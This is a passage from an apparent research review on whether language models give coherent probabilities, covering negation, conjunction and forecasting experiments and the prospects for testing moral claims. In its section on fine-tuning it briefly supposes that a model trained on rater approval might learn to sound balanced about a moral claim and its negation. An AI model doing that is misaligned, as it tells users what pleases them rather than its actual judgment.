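The argument concerns verbalized probabilities and bets. It does not show that token probabilities are incoherent, because semantic coherence assumes that token probabilities fit together. In another of Goldstein's examples, a model gives "yes" a token probability of 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.8 for "A or B", where A and B exclude each other. These probabilities are coherent, but with greedy selection the model answers "no" to A, "no" to B and "yes" to "A or B", which is inconsistent.

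A model could avoid this problem by giving up semantic coherence. For example, if "no" is the most likely answer for both A and B, the model could make "no" the most likely answer for "A or B" too. Goldstein replies that this would make the model a worse predictor of text, since people who accept A usually also accept "A or B".

Uncertainty seems the weakest of his premises. He defends it by noting that training text contains many different claims about likelihood, and that developers penalize extreme predictions in training. He considers fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, irrelevant to the argument, but it can change which answers are rewarded. Suppose developers ask a model for the probabilities of future events and score each answer by its squared error. The model would do best by stating the average, say 21%, every time, because spreading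 its answers around that figure would worsen its score. Training like this might remove the uncertainty his argument depends on. Nobody can score moral answers against an agreed truth, but a habit learned on forecasts might carry over to them.

Goldstein's proof of incoherence under greedy selection requires more than uncertainty. The most likely hypothesis must have a probability below 0.5, and there must be a pair of claims for which the other hypotheses disagree with each other about each claim but agree about the combination. He expects such cases to be common but leaves it to experiments to measure how often they occur.

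Goldstein accepts that a model can be coherent within one conversation. If it has already answered 30% and 40%, those answers are part of the text it is continuing, so it can answer 70% to the next question. He suggests that each conversation might therefore count as a separate agent. A model that answers 0.7 for "wrong" in one conversation and 0.4 for "not wrong" in another would then resemble two people who disagree. A bettor could profit from two such people even if each is coherent.

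*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to compare the answers anyway: all the questions are about the same possible states of the world, so asking them separately only produces separate estimates of quantities that must be consistent with each other. This view is more useful to someone who relies on the model, because if she buys a ticket at each of the two prices, she loses 10p however many agents we count.

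The argument applies less strongly to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Even though it predicts one word at a time, such a model could list the three hypotheses about assisted dying, calculate the averages and answer 46% for "either". It may still be incoherent across conversations if it reasons differently in each one, for example by giving the hypotheses different weights. More reasoning also doesn't reliably make models more coherent. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven models on the rule that connects P(A) with P(A given B) and P(A given not-B), and found that the two most coherent models reasoned the least.

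### Two authors who disagree

Dragonevskiy identifies a different problem, which lies in what training rewards. Suppose two authors wrote equal amounts of a model's training text. Anna always calls eating factory-farmed meat wrong, and Ben always denies it. Anna writes 70% of her text in a formal style and 30% in a casual style, and Ben does the reverse.

Training rewards a model for predicting what comes next, so the ideal model uses every clue to who is writing. Suppose half the training passages on whether eating meat is wrong are by Anna, who always answers "wrong" and writes formally 70% of the time. The rest are by another writer, who always answers "not wrong" and writes formally 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a formal passage is Anna's is (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7. The ideal model therefore gives "wrong" a probability of 0.7 after a formal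 question and 0.3 after a casual one. If it trades at those probabilities, a bettor can ask casually and pay 30p for a ticket worth £1 if eating meat is wrong, then ask formally and sell an identical ticket for 70p. The payouts cancel, so he keeps 40p whether or not eating meat is wrong, which is 0.2 per unit of total stake across the two tickets.

In general, if each author writes a fraction (1 + ρ)/2 of their text in their usual style, the ideal predictor's two answers are (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 – ρ)/2, and the bettor gains ρ, which is 0.4 here.

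This model would pass a negation check in either style. It gives 0.7 to "wrong" and 0.3 to "not wrong" when asked formally, and 0.3 and 0.7 when asked casually. But if a tester asked about "wrong" formally and "not wrong" casually, the answers would sum to 1.4. A tester has to vary the style of the questions to find this kind of incoherence.

In the training text, a formal style is evidence that Anna is writing, and Anna thinks eating meat is wrong, so a natural defense of the model is that each answer is a correct inference. Dragonevskiy accepts this but points out that a user's question was not written by Anna or Ben. A user's choice to ask casually is not evidence about the ethics of eating meat. The model has in effect answered a question about what a certain kind of writer would say, much like a model that reports an opinion poll when a user wants its credence.

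The objection to the model holds only if the two questions mean the same thing. If the formal question mentions that the animals live in cages and the casual one mentions that the meat is cheap, different answers might be justified, because those facts could matter morally. A tester should change the tone, dialect or format while keeping the facts fixed.

More text or a larger model would not remove this incoherence, because 0.7 and 0.3 are already the best possible predictions. Dragonevskiy concludes that developers must add a training method that compares a model's answers across wordings, and he reports experiments with one. Scale can still improve other kinds of coherence. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models updated their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' theorem when a prompt contained new evidence. Those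 models were not fine-tuned, so text prediction alone can somewhat improve this kind of coherence.

The result also undermines part of Goldstein's case, his expectation that accurate prediction pushes token probabilities toward semantic coherence. Here, two questions with the same meaning get different answers, so predicting those answers accurately makes the probabilities less coherent.

Moral questions seem especially prone to this problem, since moral opinions often correlate with religion, politics and education, which also affect how people write. The gap should be largest on contested questions. If Anna's side had written 95% of the text, the answers would be about 0.98 and 0.89 instead of 0.7 and 0.3. A test limited to claims that nearly everyone accepts could therefore miss most of the effect. The theorem describes a pure text predictor, but developers train assistants to answer in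 a consistent character, so experiments are needed to show how much of the effect survives fine-tuning.

### Probabilities of sentences

Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, show that a model's confidence in sentences is incoherent if we measure it by the probability that the model will produce them. After some prompt, a model might give a probability of 0.02 to "Eating factory-farmed meat is wrong" and 0.01 to "Eating factory-farmed meat is not wrong". These should total 1 but total 0.03, and they will always fall short if the model gives any probability to other sentences. Logical truths should each have a probability of 1, but they can't all have it, because they are alternative continuations whose probabilities total at most 1.

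The proof is correct, but it has little bearing on the answers that a coherence test collects. A person who rarely says "either lying is wrong or it isn't" may still be certain that it is true. The proof does not apply to probabilities that a model states in words, and a tester who reads token probabilities can avoid the problem by asking a yes-or-no question and comparing only the probabilities of the two answers.

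### Whether the numbers are credences

Even a well-chosen number may not be a credence. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers who attribute confidence to models usually mean it literally, as a mental state that helps explain the model's behavior. They find it plausible that models have such states, but consider the evidence inconclusive. For example, some models can navigate a simulated environment described in text. Degrees of confidence about the environment might explain this ability, but so might statistical patterns in language. Researchers can also use a model's internal activity to predict, better than chance, whether a sentence it is processing is true. This suggests that the model has information about truth, but not that it has a degree of confidence in each claim.

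Keeling and Street also doubt that the usual methods would measure credences even if models had them. A single verbalized probability depends on a random draw, even when the model reasons first. Asking many times gives a distribution of answers, but that distribution depends on settings the user can change, such as temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favors probable tokens. They suggest using the temperature from training and sampling from the full range of tokens, but see no established reason why the resulting distribution should reveal a credence. Testers who use token probabilities instead must decide which answers to count. "Yes" and "absolutely" both express agreement, but it is unclear how to combine a probability of 0.7 for "yes" with 0.12 for "probably". The numbers also change when the tester rewords the question.

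A model that gives 0.7 to "wrong" and 0.4 to "not wrong" fails a coherence test, but it may have incoherent credences, coherent credences that the method measures badly, or no credences at all. The test shows only that the answers conflict, which is reason enough for a user not to rely on both.

More recent work makes the skeptical explanations less likely for capable models, at least outside ethics. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single hidden degree of belief could account for a model's answers to many questions about the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked the model for 16 outputs, including probabilities, decisions and bets, then inferred the degree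 of belief from some outputs and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put outcomes in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, and verbalized probabilities were relatively good measures of the hidden degree of belief.

The link between a model's verbalized probabilities and its later choices gives those probabilities some of the support that Keeling and Street found missing. It also counts against Goldstein's suggestion that incoherent outputs may prevent models from having beliefs. Smolin and Wilder treat each answer as a noisy reading of the belief, so a small violation of the axioms could be noise. They also found that beliefs change as a model reasons, so its answers in two conversations may reflect different beliefs. These results may not hold for moral claims, where a model might state a probability based on one credence and give advice based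 on another. A moral version of the experiment could test this by asking for advice and choices as well as probabilities.

Researchers can also try to estimate credences from a model's internal activity. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that such estimates were rarely exactly coherent but generally needed only modest adjustments to become so.

### Which models ought to be coherent

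Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, are more willing to identify credences with token probabilities. They ask a model "Is it the case that A?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, such as "yes" and "yeah", and of all the ways of disagreeing. Then:

credence in A = probability of agreeing / (probability of agreeing + probability of disagreeing)

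If a model gives probability 0.56 to agreeing, 0.24 to disagreeing and 0.2 to other replies, its credence is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.24) = 0.7. This division excludes the other replies, which cause the shortfall in Asher and Bhar's proof. The definition does not guarantee that the model's credences in A and not-A sum to 1, because its credence in not-A comes from a separate question. Hofweber and colleagues leave this negation rule out of the definition because they regard it as a standard that credences should meet, not part of what a credence is.

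By this definition, a test of token probabilities directly measures the coherence of a model's credences. A test of verbalized probabilities measures the coherence of the model's claims about probabilities, such as "there is a 70% probability that this is wrong." Either set of probabilities could be coherent while the other is not.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that incoherent credences are generally not a fault in a model trained only to predict text. Its task is to match its training text, which contains contradictions, so it would perform worse if it were always coherent. They call such a model arational, meaning that standards of rationality do not apply to it. For the ideal predictor of Anna's and Ben's writing, a coherence test would measure how far Anna and Ben disagree and how well their styles distinguish them.

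Fine-tuning can change this. If developers reward a model for truthful answers, its internal states acquire the aim of being true, and Hofweber and colleagues think these states can then be beliefs. The accuracy argument for coherence then applies to them as it does to people's beliefs.

It is less clear that fine-tuning trains a model to give true answers to moral questions. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback may tie a model to what the raters believe instead of to the truth. Raters can often look up the answer to a factual question. For a moral question, they may reward whatever sounds balanced or inoffensive, and a model could learn to sound balanced about both a claim and its negation. If the model's moral answers are trained only to win approval, the accuracy argument provides no reason why they should be coherent. But if a developer wants the model to have calibrated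 moral uncertainty, as Anthropic says it does, incoherent answers fall short of that goal.

Even when coherence norms apply to a model, a failed test may not show how well the model responds to them. A fine-tuned assistant still carries what it learned from contradictory text, so its incoherence may come from a failure of rationality or from having learned that text well. Hofweber and colleagues propose to separate these explanations by training models from scratch on text whose incoherence they control. In their early results, models trained on more incoherent text appeared to have more incoherent internal probabilities.

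## Experiments with language models on factual claims and forecasts

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 for the probabilities of future events, singly and in combination, such as rain and cold on a random day in England in 2025. They combined the answers into sums that would equal zero if the probabilities were coherent. The models' sums deviated from zero in much the same pattern as people's. Larger models were more coherent, but none was fully coherent.

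In 2025, language models still often broke the simplest rule of probability, that the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to 1. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, used claims whose truth is uncertain, such as that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. GPT-4o's two probabilities summed to less than 0.9 or more than 1.1 for 59 of 100 claims. Asking it to think step by step only reduced this to 56.

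### How incoherent recent models are

Andrews and Sarkar ran the broadest recent test. They used stock returns because the logical relations between the questions are beyond dispute. They gave each model a stock's returns for the past 60 days and asked it to forecast the next day's. They divided the possible returns into four ranges: a fall of more than one standard deviation, a smaller fall, a rise of less than one standard deviation, and a larger rise. They asked about each range and every combination of two or three ranges, 14 events in all. They did this for 100 pairs of a stock and a date with 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. They collected 365,100 answers, including those from follow-up experiments.

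The average arbitrage profit ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Since this profit is also the distance to the nearest coherent answers, the largest change to any answer needed for coherence averaged 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and about 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. For comparison, the earlier pair of 0.7 and 0.4 gave a profit of 0.05.

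Some of GPT-OSS-120B's errors were larger than its average suggests. Its profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding can't explain these figures, because the models gave four decimal places, which limits the profit from rounding to 0.00005. Andrews and Sarkar chose GPT-OSS-120B for most of their follow-up experiments partly because it had looked unusually coherent in early trials, so it is not a typical model.

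### What made the answers less coherent

In one follow-up, GPT-OSS-120B was given the returns of two stocks and answered questions about each stock separately and about both together. Adding the joint questions raised the average profit by 0.0024. Extra questions can never lower the profit, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely the questions were logically related. In a linked set, four questions split one event, a sharp fall in stock A, into cases where stock B falls sharply, falls slightly, rises slightly or rises sharply. Those four probabilities must add up to the probability that stock A falls sharply, which was also in the set. In the comparison sets, the joint questions were spread over different events, so their probabilities did not have to add up in this way. The profit was 0.001 higher for the linked sets, and 0.002 higher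 when the questions linked two days instead of two stocks. These are large increases for a model whose average profit on the basic questions was 0.002.

Adding a short, irrelevant note from the person requesting the forecast reduced coherence more, in some cases raising the profit about tenfold. Even "I had coffee this morning, by the way" made the answers less coherent, as did a remark that the person's phone battery was at 70%. The profit rose most when the note expressed optimism about the stock, and when the person admitted to knowing little about forecasting but reported a gut feeling of around 70%.

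A user's optimism might be evidence about the stock, but a coherent forecaster who treated it as evidence would lower the probability of a loss by as much as it raised the probability of a gain. All 14 questions came with the note about a gut feeling, so a model that moved toward 70% each time would tend to give both an event and its complement a probability too close to 70%.

Relevant information could also make the answers less coherent. Naming the company raised the profit slightly, and adding a news headline about the company raised it a lot. A summary of how many past returns had fallen in each range made the answers more coherent, but telling the model to count the returns itself and then apply its judgment made them much less coherent.

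GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time, and averaging the runs made it only modestly more coherent. Random drawing, which Goldstein argues makes models incoherent, therefore explains little of this model's incoherence.

Andrews and Sarkar also asked about single days two, five and ten years after the original date. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but the average profits on them were 0.008, 0.007 and 0.008, about four times the next-day figure.

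### Noise, readout, confidence and double negatives

A model can fail a negation check, or do worse on it than another model, for reasons that have little to do with how coherent its judgments are. Li and colleagues designed controls for four such reasons. They compared Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B with Jev, a TypeSafe model that answers with a probability instead of text.

The researchers used 160 items, each with three possible labels. In 100 of them, the models had to decide whether one sentence entailed another, contradicted it or did neither. The other 60 were medical research questions with passages of evidence that supported "yes", "no" or neither. For each label on each item, the researchers asked whether it applied and whether it did not. This gave 480 pairs of probabilities, and each pair should sum to 1. They collected both token probabilities and verbalized probabilities from Qwen.

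| | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B, token | Qwen3.8-27B, verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Pairs that missed by more than 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs with both probabilities above 0.5 | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with both probabilities below 0.5 | 1 | 196 | 10 |

The readout (the way a tester obtains the probability) made a large difference. Qwen's probabilities for a statement and its negation summed to 0.74 on average when read from tokens and to 1.05 when verbalized. A tester who used only token probabilities would think the model was too ready to reject both, while one who used only verbalized probabilities would think it was too ready to accept both. The verbalized probabilities were also crude, with 70% of them at either 0.05 or 0.95, so their sums were usually close to 1 and otherwise far from it.

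Li and colleagues asked Jev every question twice to measure noise. They used the differences between the two runs to calculate that a perfectly coherent model with the same amount of noise would miss by 0.013 on average. Jev missed by about five times as much.

To control for confidence, the researchers looked only at the 253 pairs where Jev and Qwen's token readout gave the label similar probabilities. On these pairs Jev missed by 0.028 and Qwen by 0.257, so the gap was as large as before.

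Double negatives such as "not contradiction" don't explain the gap either. When the researchers removed the labels "contradiction" and "negative", Qwen's average miss rose from 0.293 to 0.385, because it had done better on the double negatives than on plain labels such as "entailment". It gave "entailment" an average probability of 0.11 and "not entailment" only 0.42.

These controls make it unlikely that the difference between the two models is an accident of measurement. They don't show how well Qwen can do, because the researchers had switched off its step-by-step reasoning.

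### Three options

Jev did fairly well on negation, but when it was asked about each of the three labels separately, its probabilities summed to 1.14 on average. The sum exceeded 1 on 159 of the 160 items.

Li and colleagues traced this excess mostly to statements of the form "the label is X", without using the correct labels. Exactly one of the three labels applies to each item, so coherent probabilities for them must sum to 1 and average 1/3, whichever label is correct. The probabilities of their negations must average 2/3. Jev's average for "the label is X" was 0.380, which is 0.047 too high, while its average for "the label is not X" was only 0.007 too high. The probabilities of a statement and its negation therefore summed to 1 + 0.047 + 0.007 = 1.054 on average, and those of the three labels exceeded 1 by 3 × 0.047, or about 0.14.

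When the question described the complement without "not", as one of the other two labels, Jev's answers were 0.043 too low on average, which almost cancelled the 0.047 excess. These pairs summed to 1.004 on average, so reporting only the average sum would have hidden the typical pair's error of 0.054.

Jev's probabilities for the three options summed to more than 1, which matches the human pattern that support theory describes. But the theory also predicts that a complement seems more probable when it is spelled out, as in "neutral or contradiction", than when it is described as "not entailment". Jev gave the spelled-out version a probability 0.05 lower. Qwen's token probabilities for the three labels summed to only 0.71, so models do not generally err in the human direction.

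When the researchers asked Jev which of the three labels applied, its probabilities always summed to 1, because it divides a fixed total among the options. These probabilities differed from its yes-or-no answers about the same labels by 0.09 on average. Asking a model to divide 100% among "obligatory", "optional" and "wrong" would also guarantee a correct total and hide any conflict with its answers about each label separately.

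Jev was incoherent mainly when it was unsure. The average error on its negation pairs was 0.142 when its probability for the label was between 0.3 and 0.7, but only 0.018 when it was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. Qwen's token probabilities were no more coherent when they were confident, but they were less coherent on sentence pairs whose labels people disagreed about. The researchers found no such link for Jev.

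### Negation or rewording

A model might fail a negation check only because any change of wording shifts its answers. Li and colleagues did not test paraphrases, and they acknowledge that their results may partly reflect sensitivity to wording. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, included paraphrases in their tests of three small models with 3 or 4 billion parameters: Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B.

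The model plays a member of a group who updates a probability after seeing the other members' probabilities. In one test, a sealed box contains a single token that is either red or blue. One request gives the model the claim that the token is red, its own current probability of 0.25, and four peers' probabilities of 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. A separate request gives it the claim that the token is blue and subtracts every probability from 1, which makes its own 0.75 and its peers' 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. Both requests contain the same information, so the two answers should sum to 1.

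All three models failed this test on average. The gap between their sums and 1 was two to ten times as large as the change in an answer when a question was paraphrased, so general sensitivity to wording can't account for the failures. The word "not" can't account for them either, since "red" and "blue" don't contain it. Replacing "blue" with "not red" increased the average gap for Qwen and Llama but reduced it for Gemma. Averaging 80 answers to each question did not eliminate the gap, and reminding the models that complementary probabilities sum to 1 reduced it for some and increased it for others.

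Imel and Qi then wrote negations of 48 real claims that fact-checkers had investigated, and gave Qwen3-4B both the claims and the negations. The model's probabilities for a claim and its negation, which should sum to 1, summed to 1.19 on average, and the average distance from 1 was 0.33. For claims the fact-checkers had refuted, the average sum was 1.02 because sums above and below 1 cancelled out, but the average distance from 1 was 0.29.

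The errors can also persist when a model's answers are fed into its next decision. The researchers simulated two groups of eight agents that started as mirror images, one considering a claim and the other its complement. After five rounds of exchanging probabilities, the groups were no longer mirror images for any of the three models. Larger models may do much better, and an ordinary user's question doesn't include a list of other people's probabilities. The most useful part of the experiment is its comparison with paraphrases, which a test on moral claims could copy.

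### GPT-5's near-perfect complements

Li and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's GPT-5, a model from August 2025, followed the negation rule almost perfectly. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave the model a task that American participants had done shortly before the 2020 presidential election. The task was to estimate how likely Donald Trump or Joe Biden was to win particular states, singly and in combination. GPT-5 answered 78 questions in each of 553 sessions, each time taking the role of a participant with a given age, gender, education and home state.

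| | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from 1 of "Trump wins" plus "Biden wins" | 0.00004 | 0.248 |
| Conjunctions rated above one of their parts | 18.8% | 58.5% |
| "Either … or" claims rated below one of their parts | 18.7% | 57.5% |

GPT-5 was far more coherent than people on every measure, but it broke the limits on combined claims in 18.8% of cases. *OptimismBench* found rates of 10% or less for five models. When GPT-5 rated a conjunction too high, it nearly always rated it above only the less probable of its parts, not above both.

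The design of the experiment may explain why GPT-5 did so much better on complements. The six questions about single states came first in every session, and GPT-5 had access to its last seven answers. So when it gave Biden's chances in Ohio after Trump's, its answer for Trump was always available, and it only had to subtract that from 100. By the time it reached most of the combinations, its answers about single states were no longer available. Andrews and Sarkar found a similar effect in GPT-OSS-120B, which was more coherent when an event and its complement were in the same query. It became less coherent when the query contained two events that were not complements and neither of which entailed the other.

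GPT-5 also passed a harder check, in which its probabilities for the four possible combinations of results in two states summed to a total that differed from 1 by only 0.001 on average. It could probably see some of its earlier answers here too, because questions about the same two states came in the same block. Imannezhad and colleagues did not vary how many answers GPT-5 could see, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of this coherence came from grasping the rule and how much from using earlier answers.

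Knowledge of the election result does not explain the model's performance. When the researchers asked about the 2028 election and named only the parties, error rates fell to 12.9% for conjunctions and 14.7% for "either … or" claims, and complements stayed about as coherent as before.

### Coherence and accuracy

Forecasts, unlike moral claims, eventually turn out true or false, so researchers can check whether coherent models are also accurate. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared error. They ranked the 15 models by coherence and by accuracy, and the correlation between the rankings was 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Coherence varied much more than accuracy. The arbitrage profits differed by a factor of about 100, while the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

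Part of this link between coherence and accuracy is arithmetic. Moving 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.65 and 0.35, as in the earlier example, improves accuracy slightly whichever claim is true. Imel and Qi calculate that if the two probabilities sum to 1 + d, lowering both by d/2 reduces the average squared error by exactly d²/4. The reduction is only 0.0025 when d is 0.1, but it is 0.04 when d is 0.4, about twice the range of Brier scores among the 15 models. Incoherence alone could therefore account for much of the difference in accuracy between the most and least coherent models.

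Paleka and colleagues studied which rules are most closely linked to accuracy. They tested models from 2024, with and without step-by-step reasoning, on 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 they generated from news articles. Their ten checks covered negation, paraphrase, entailment, the limits on the probabilities of "A and B" and "A or B", two sums that connect "and" with "or", the product rule for two and for three claims, and the rule that splits P(A) according to whether B is true.

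The table shows five of these checks. The correlations compare each model's average violation with its Brier score, so a high correlation means that the more coherent models were also more accurate. The failure rates are for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on the questions from forecasting sites. A violation counts as a failure if it is at least as serious as giving 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation.

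| Check | o1-mini's failure rate | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 0.60 | –0.36 |
| Same probability for paraphrases | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Limits on "A or B" | 48% | 0.14 | –0.24 |
| Limits on "A and B" | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Product rule | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |

Of these five rules, the product rule was the best guide to accuracy on both sets of questions. Violations of the negation rule predicted errors on one set but not on the news questions, where the correlation was –0.36. That correlation could easily be due to chance, because it was based on only about a dozen combinations of model and prompt. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a model can pass a negation check by subtracting the claim's probability from 1, whereas the product rule requires it to judge how one claim bears on another.

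More capable models may be better at both coherence and accuracy, so these correlations don't show that coherence makes a model accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy particular rules, the forecasts became more consistent on those rules but did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent on other rules.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* reports that coherence and correctness do not rise together. It also found that two common methods of measuring a model's confidence gave scores bunched near 1, which left little room for coherence violations and can make a model look more coherent than it is. In 31% of checks using a method that gave more varied scores, a more specific claim was rated more probable than a claim it entails.

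### What to expect on moral claims

Of the rules tested here, capable models follow the negation rule most closely, at least when they can see both questions or their own earlier answers. They are less reliable when their separate answers about three or more options have to sum correctly, and when they have to combine claims with "and" or "or". A moral test with only negation pairs would probably make a capable model look more coherent than it is.

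The warnings about method should apply to moral claims almost unchanged. A token probability and a verbalized probability can err in opposite directions on the same question, whatever its topic. The average sum can be close to 1 even if most pairs have sums far from 1. A casual remark by the user may matter even more in ethics, because people who ask about eating meat often reveal what they hope to hear. The saving of d²/4 also applies if exactly one of the two moral claims is true, because the calculation doesn't depend on which one it is.

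Some evidence suggests that violations will be larger on contested moral questions than on easy factual ones. Jev was least coherent where it was least certain. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* compared three kinds of factual claim, using probabilities estimated from the internal activity of 12 models. The typical adjustment needed to make the probabilities coherent was 0.015 for claims about which country a city is in, 0.052 for claims about what a drug treats, and 0.062 for definitions of words, which are often ambiguous. Moral words such as "wrong" are at least as open to interpretation. A model like Jev would probably show very little incoherence on claims that almost nobody disputes, such as that torturing prisoners for fun is wrong.

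GPT-OSS-120B's profit of 0.002 is a poor guide to how coherent a similar model would be on moral questions, because GPT-OSS-120B had 60 past returns to work from. A forecaster that counts how many returns fall in each range will automatically produce coherent probabilities. There are no comparable data to count for a question such as whether eating factory-farmed meat is wrong. GPT-5's score on complements is also a poor guide, unless the tester of moral questions also lets the model see its previous answers.

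The correlation between coherence and accuracy would be the most useful of these findings in ethics, but it is the hardest to justify there. On forecasts, a model that understands the world better can be both more accurate and more coherent, and researchers can confirm this when the events happen. A model could become more coherent about ethics just by getting better at logic and arithmetic, without getting better at judging what matters morally. So if one model's moral probabilities satisfy the product rule and another's do not, the forecasting results give little reason to trust the first model more on whether eating meat is wrong.

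## Experiments with language models on moral questions

Nobody seems to have fully tested whether language models' probabilities for moral claims are coherent. Searches of preprints found no study in which a language model gives the probability of a moral claim together with the probabilities of its negation, of conjunctions that include it, or of the claim given another. An informal test may exist on a blog or forum. Coherence studies with non-moral questions are easier to find. In one, *Latent Coherence*, the least coherent of seven models was about 4.5 times as incoherent as the most coherent.

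Researchers have put thousands of moral dilemmas to language models, and a few of their studies come close to testing coherence. Most of the studies record which option a model picks rather than its credence in a moral claim.

### Four different numbers

Suppose a user has to choose between chicken and beef, both factory-farmed, and asks a model which is less bad. The user repeats the question 100 times, then asks two more questions about eating the beef.

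| Quantity | The model's figure |
|---|---|
| How often it picks beef | 70 of 100 answers |
| Token probability of "beef" | 0.7 |
| Stated credence that eating the beef is wrong | 0.9 |
| Forecast of the share of adults who would call it wrong | 20% |

These four figures are compatible. The model may rate beef above chicken because one cow provides as much meat as many chickens, and still assign a probability near 1 to the claim that eating either is wrong.

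The model's 70% rate of picking beef is not a credence of 0.7 that beef is the less bad choice. A person who was 70% confident of that, and had no other reason to prefer either meat, would pick beef every time. The model's rate also depends on the temperature, which a user can change without giving the model any new reason to favor beef. If its token probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3 at a temperature of 1, it will pick beef about 84% of the time at 0.5, 60% of the time at 2, and every time at 0.

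A model's choices are also a poor guide to human opinion. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a literature review by MINT Lab, cites a test of 52 models on dilemmas about self-driving cars. GPT-4's preferences about whom to spare scored above 0.9 for strength, compared with about 0.6 for people's preferences.

Some studies use numbers that could be mistaken for a model's moral credences. *Value Entanglement* (2026) asks models to rate acts from –10 (most wrong) to 10 (most virtuous), which measures how wrong or virtuous an act is, not how probable it is that the act is wrong. *Accounting for Context* (2026) does use credences, 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology (the view that some acts are right or wrong whatever their consequences), but it chose them as an example and did not get them from a model.

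### Surveys of models' choices

The usual survey method comes from Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. They gave 28 models 687 scenarios with a clearly better action, such as stopping for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to tell a white lie. For each action, they defined an "action likelihood" as the total probability of all responses that amount to choosing it. Hofweber and colleagues define a credence similarly, but they add up the probabilities of responses that agree with a claim.

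Many companies don't reveal token probabilities, so Scherrer and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 1 and counted them. They presented each scenario in six forms, using three templates and both orders of the actions, and averaged the results. However, a model that always chooses the action listed first has an average of 0.5, the same as a model that chooses at random. Scherrer and colleagues therefore separately measured how much the answers varied between forms and how uncertain the model was within each form. Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones, but some were uncertain even in clear scenarios because their answers depended on the wording.

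These data can test whether a model gives the same probability when a question is reworded, but not whether it follows the negation rule, because the probabilities of the two actions sum to 1 by construction. Even if the model gave a separate credence that each action is wrong, the two credences would not have to sum to 1, since both actions in an ambiguous scenario may be wrong.

Later studies often mix token probabilities with counted choices. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) tested eight models on 78 moral dilemmas, using token probabilities for seven of them and 20 sampled answers for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose token probabilities are not available. At a temperature of 1, the two methods estimate the same quantity, but 20 answers give only a rough estimate. If the true probability is 0.7, the estimate will often be off by 0.1. Neither method involves asking the model how confident it is.

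A model's choices can also fail to show its uncertainty. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models choosing between patients almost never expressed indecision, even when the task explicitly allowed it. According to the paper, this may convey more confidence than people express about the same decisions.

Asking a model directly for its confidence yields little information if it gives nearly the same number every time. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) examined 31 of a small model's responses to moral dilemmas. All 31 included a confidence rating, even though several made no definite choice. In one set of prompts, every rating was 8 or 9 out of 10. Researchers can't use these ratings to test any probability rule, because the model did not rate the opposite answers.

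*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that, on questions outside ethics, a model's stated confidence was a better predictor of whether it would stand by its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was correct. A high confidence rating on a moral dilemma might likewise reflect the model's readiness to commit to an answer.

### "Should" and "should not"

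The study closest to a negation check is Elkins and Chun's *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026). They gave 16 models 14 dilemmas from fields such as medicine, finance and war. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. In separate requests, a model had to agree or disagree that "he should rob the store" and that he should not. Elkins and Chun collected 30 answers to each version.

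They reasoned that a coherent model's rates of agreement with "should" and "should not" will sum to 100%. The sums below come from unrounded figures.

| Models | Agree with "should" | Agree with "should not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open-weight models | 24% | 23% | 46% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 66% | 92% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 79% | 116% |

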